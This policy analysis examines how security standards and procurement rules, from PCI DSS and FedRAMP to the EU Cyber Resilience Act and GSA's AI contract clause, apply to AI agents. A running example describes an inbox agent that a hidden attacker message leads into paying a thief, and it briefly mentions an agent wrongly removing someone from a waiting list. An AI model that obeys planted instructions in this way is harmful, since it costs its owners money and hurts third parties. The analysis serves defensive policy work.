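Firms often pass the yearly assessment and then fall out of compliance. Verizon, which assesses merchants, reported that 55% of organisations met every requirement at an interim check in 2016, and only 28% in 2019. Target passed in September 2013, and within three months thieves had taken 40 million card numbers. Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had been fully compliant at the time of its breach. This is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators who check a breached firm against a long list of requirements will nearly always find one that it missed. The standard has probably helped most by giving shops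 a reason to leave card data to a specialist processor instead of holding it themselves.

FedRAMP began in 2011 so that one assessment of a cloud service would serve every US federal agency. GAO reported in 2024 that agencies' and providers' estimates of the cost of FedRAMP authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted different things. In 2019, GAO had found that 15 of 24 large agencies sometimes used cloud services without this authorisation, so the government did not always enforce its own rule.

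Amazon and Microsoft run separate government clouds for the most sensitive work, and their ordinary customers don't automatically get the same restrictions. But Amazon's ordinary American data centres also hold a FedRAMP authorisation, so some of the government's requirements reach other buyers. Smaller providers have long struggled to find an agency willing to sponsor their application. FedRAMP 20x, a redesign begun in 2025, replaces some of the paperwork with automated checks and aims to remove the need for a sponsor.

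In the first three schemes, the firm under test usually chooses and pays its tester. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative on polluting factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution. A government that buys agents could similarly charge developers a fee and choose the laboratory itself.

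### Why Washington dropped supplier attestation

The fourth scheme required a supplier to sign a statement that it followed certain secure development practices before a federal agency could use its software. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the rule in September 2022, and the government approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. A false statement could bring legal penalties, but in most cases nobody examined the software.

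OMB withdrew the rule on 23 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports that OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs, and did not address insecure hardware. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

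"Unproven" is fair, since nobody had measured the effect in the 22 months after the form's approval. "Burdensome" is more doubtful. Steve Lipner, who heads the software security industry group SAFECode, complains in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework and that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet them anyway. If so, the form was little burden to good suppliers, but it also did little to change their practices. Its main effect would have been on weaker suppliers, who had to improve, stay out of the federal market or risk making a false statement.

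Agencies may still use the common attestation form, but each can now set its own requirements, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). This could suit AI agents, whose risk depends heavily on the accounts and limits each agency gives them. But it also means developers face many smaller buyers instead of one very large one. If 20 agencies each require a different $100,000 review of the same agent, the developer pays $2 million and still doesn't know what the next agency will require. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that the ad hoc approach will create more uncertainty for sellers.

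### What the EU requires of products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't depend on who the buyer is. It covers "products with digital elements", which McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains as hardware and software on the EU market that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. Makers must:

- design the product around an assessment of its risks, with secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access
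- sell it without known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit
- keep a list of its software components
- fix vulnerabilities free of charge during a support period, normally at least five years.

Most makers will assess their own products, but some products that matter more for security may need an outside assessment. Compliant products carry the CE mark, and national authorities enforce the rules, as Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* describes. Self-assessment resembles the American attestation, but the penalties are much heavier. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities can order a product off the market.

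NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), from the Irish government's cybersecurity agency, confirms that the reporting duty began on schedule on 11 September 2026. The main duties are still due to start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so it is too early to know whether the Act makes products safer.

A maker must report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, as TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* notes, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty also covers products sold before the Act's main rules apply, even ones the maker no longer supports. But makers don't have to search their old products for problems, according to Addleshaw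 Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

These rules are hard to apply to prompt injection. If David C is right that it may never have a complete fix, every agent that reads strangers' text has a known weakness, and a literal reading of the Act would keep all such agents off the market. Authorities are more likely to ask whether the maker limited what an attacker can do with the weakness. It is also unclear what a developer must report when thieves trick its agent at one badly configured shop. The developer could argue that the product worked as designed and the shop gave it too much access.

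### Which agents the Act reaches

The European Commission published guidance on the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but national authorities will probably follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Act covers a cloud service if a product can't perform one of its functions without the service, and the product's maker designed the service or is responsible for its design. It doesn't cover most other cloud services.

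| Agent sold or used in the EU | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Coding agent that customers install on their computers | Yes, including the developer's own cloud service that the agent needs |
| Smart-home assistant | Yes, with an outside assessment unless the maker fully applies approved European standards |
| Business agent that customers use only through a web browser | Probably not |
| Agent that Larkfield builds for its own use | No, because Larkfield doesn't put it on the market |
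| Open-source agent that volunteers publish without commercial activity | Generally not |

Larkfield's inbox agent is probably in the third row, as many business agents are. The Act therefore gives developers a small reason to deliver an agent as a web service instead of an installed program. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires many larger cloud companies to manage their security risks, but it regulates the company's operations and doesn't set requirements for each product. The Act also doesn't make Larkfield cap its refunds or limit its agent's access to the mailbox, because Larkfield uses the agent but doesn't make it. The Act could still help indirectly if a developer builds the installed and web versions of its agent from the same code.

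### What governments advise about agents

NIST has mostly asked questions and published drafts about agents. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents working together (Campus Technology, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, 2025). In January 2026 CAISI, part of NIST, asked how to measure and improve agents' security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). A month later, NIST announced its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), promising voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards.

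Later work is more specific. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how systems can identify agents and decide what each may do. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December. Buyers need a shared vocabulary because they can't write a contract that requires an agent to resist prompt injection until both sides agree on what counts as an attack and as a success.

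The most practical document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and allied agencies released in May. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to start with limited access, which they can widen as they learn how the agent behaves. Larkfield's agent already exceeds these limits because it reads customers' details and pays out money. The advice is voluntary, though it is stricter than any rule that binds an ordinary business.

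The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is also voluntary. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and include testing, supply-chain checks and monitoring. The code became the basis for a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, which binds a firm only if a law or contract refers to it.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) shows how easily a document can fail to cover a particular buyer's problem. Its ten voluntary practices include restricting network access to an approved list and building a way to stop an agent quickly. They are mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents (which it calls "super intelligence" agents), though they may also apply to deployers. But the document defines a control incident as involving only actions that nobody instructed,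 and text planted by an attacker counts as an instruction. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym waiting list might qualify, if the agencies judged that serious enough. Larkfield's agent paying a thief because of a hidden message would not qualify, although many of the recommended controls would limit the damage.

Voluntary guidance can still influence a firm through courts and insurers. A court deciding what counts as reasonable care could compare Larkfield's practices with the agencies' list, and an insurer could refuse to cover an agent that doesn't comply with it.

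### A contract clause that does bind

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, has a contract clause for AI. GSA (2026) published a draft for comment in June, and the final version took effect on 19 October. The clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar product that handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

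The seller has to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, which a small shop could hardly demand. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports several other terms:

- The seller must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or performance.
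- The government may run automated assessments of the model and suspend its use at any time.
- The seller must use its best efforts to vet AI subcontractors, and the clause passes down to those that handle government data.

The clause doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A builder working for the government could therefore run its own invoices through a poorly secured agent without breaching the clause. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, so the agency could still withdraw or change it before making a permanent rule. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some who had commented on the drafts welcomed the final text but still worry about how it will work.

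None of the terms that Wiley and Will describe sets a maximum success rate for prompt injection or limits what an agent may do unsupervised. The clause mainly protects data and keeps the government informed, so it is less likely than a product requirement to help other customers. If GSA made a developer build in a refund cap, Larkfield might get the cap too, but a right to be told about a weaker model belongs only to the buyer whose contract contains it. The developer may know within a week that an update has made its agent easier to fool, and tell the government but not the 2,000 shops that use the agent.

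| Document | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| NIST's agent initiative and drafts | Nobody |
| Allied agencies' guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Nobody |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Nobody |
| UK code of practice and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts them |
| GSA's AI clause | Sellers whose federal contracts include it, and some subcontractors |
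| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of covered products sold in the EU |

### Does a checklist go out of date too quickly?

The main objection to all these standards is that agents change faster than the standards are written. Phipps, a critic quoted in an article on longform.social, says NIST took two years to produce its earlier framework for AI risks, and in that time generative AI appeared and spread through business. Phipps sees NIST repeating this with agents. PCI DSS is slower still. Version 4.0 came out in March 2022, and its last new requirements became mandatory three years later. The length of task an agent can complete alone would grow about 500-fold in three years at the pace Trout and colleagues report.

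The usual reply is that basic security practices stay valid. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found that respondents to CAISI's questions widely agreed with this, but also thought the practices would need adapting for agents. Many respondents presumably sell software or security services, so they may prefer rules that their products already meet. Even so, the case for least privilege holds for any model, because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have.

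Basic controls need adapting for agents because a firm can satisfy an old version and get little protection. PCI DSS requires firms to review user accounts at least every six months, but an agent might run on several different models between reviews. The allied agencies recommend checking each request and giving the agent credentials that expire when the job is done. On a checklist that requires only "a limited role" for the agent, Larkfield could answer yes even if that role can refund any sum to any card.

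A longer-lasting rule would require disclosure of the most the agent can pay to a new card without a person's approval. Larkfield could check that limit with a dummy order, and switching models wouldn't change it. A buyer can also ask for a log of every payment the agent tries to make, whichever model it uses.

Rules about the model itself go out of date, so they need an expiry date. A contract could require a new attack test whenever the model changes, much as AIUC-1 requires one every quarter. But repeated tests again put small sellers at a disadvantage. If each test costs $50,000, four a year would cost a developer with 10,000 customers $20 per customer, and a start-up with 50 customers $4,000 per customer. A buyer that wants to keep start-ups in the market could pay for their tests, or require fewer tests for agents whose payments and access are strictly limited by controls outside the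 model.
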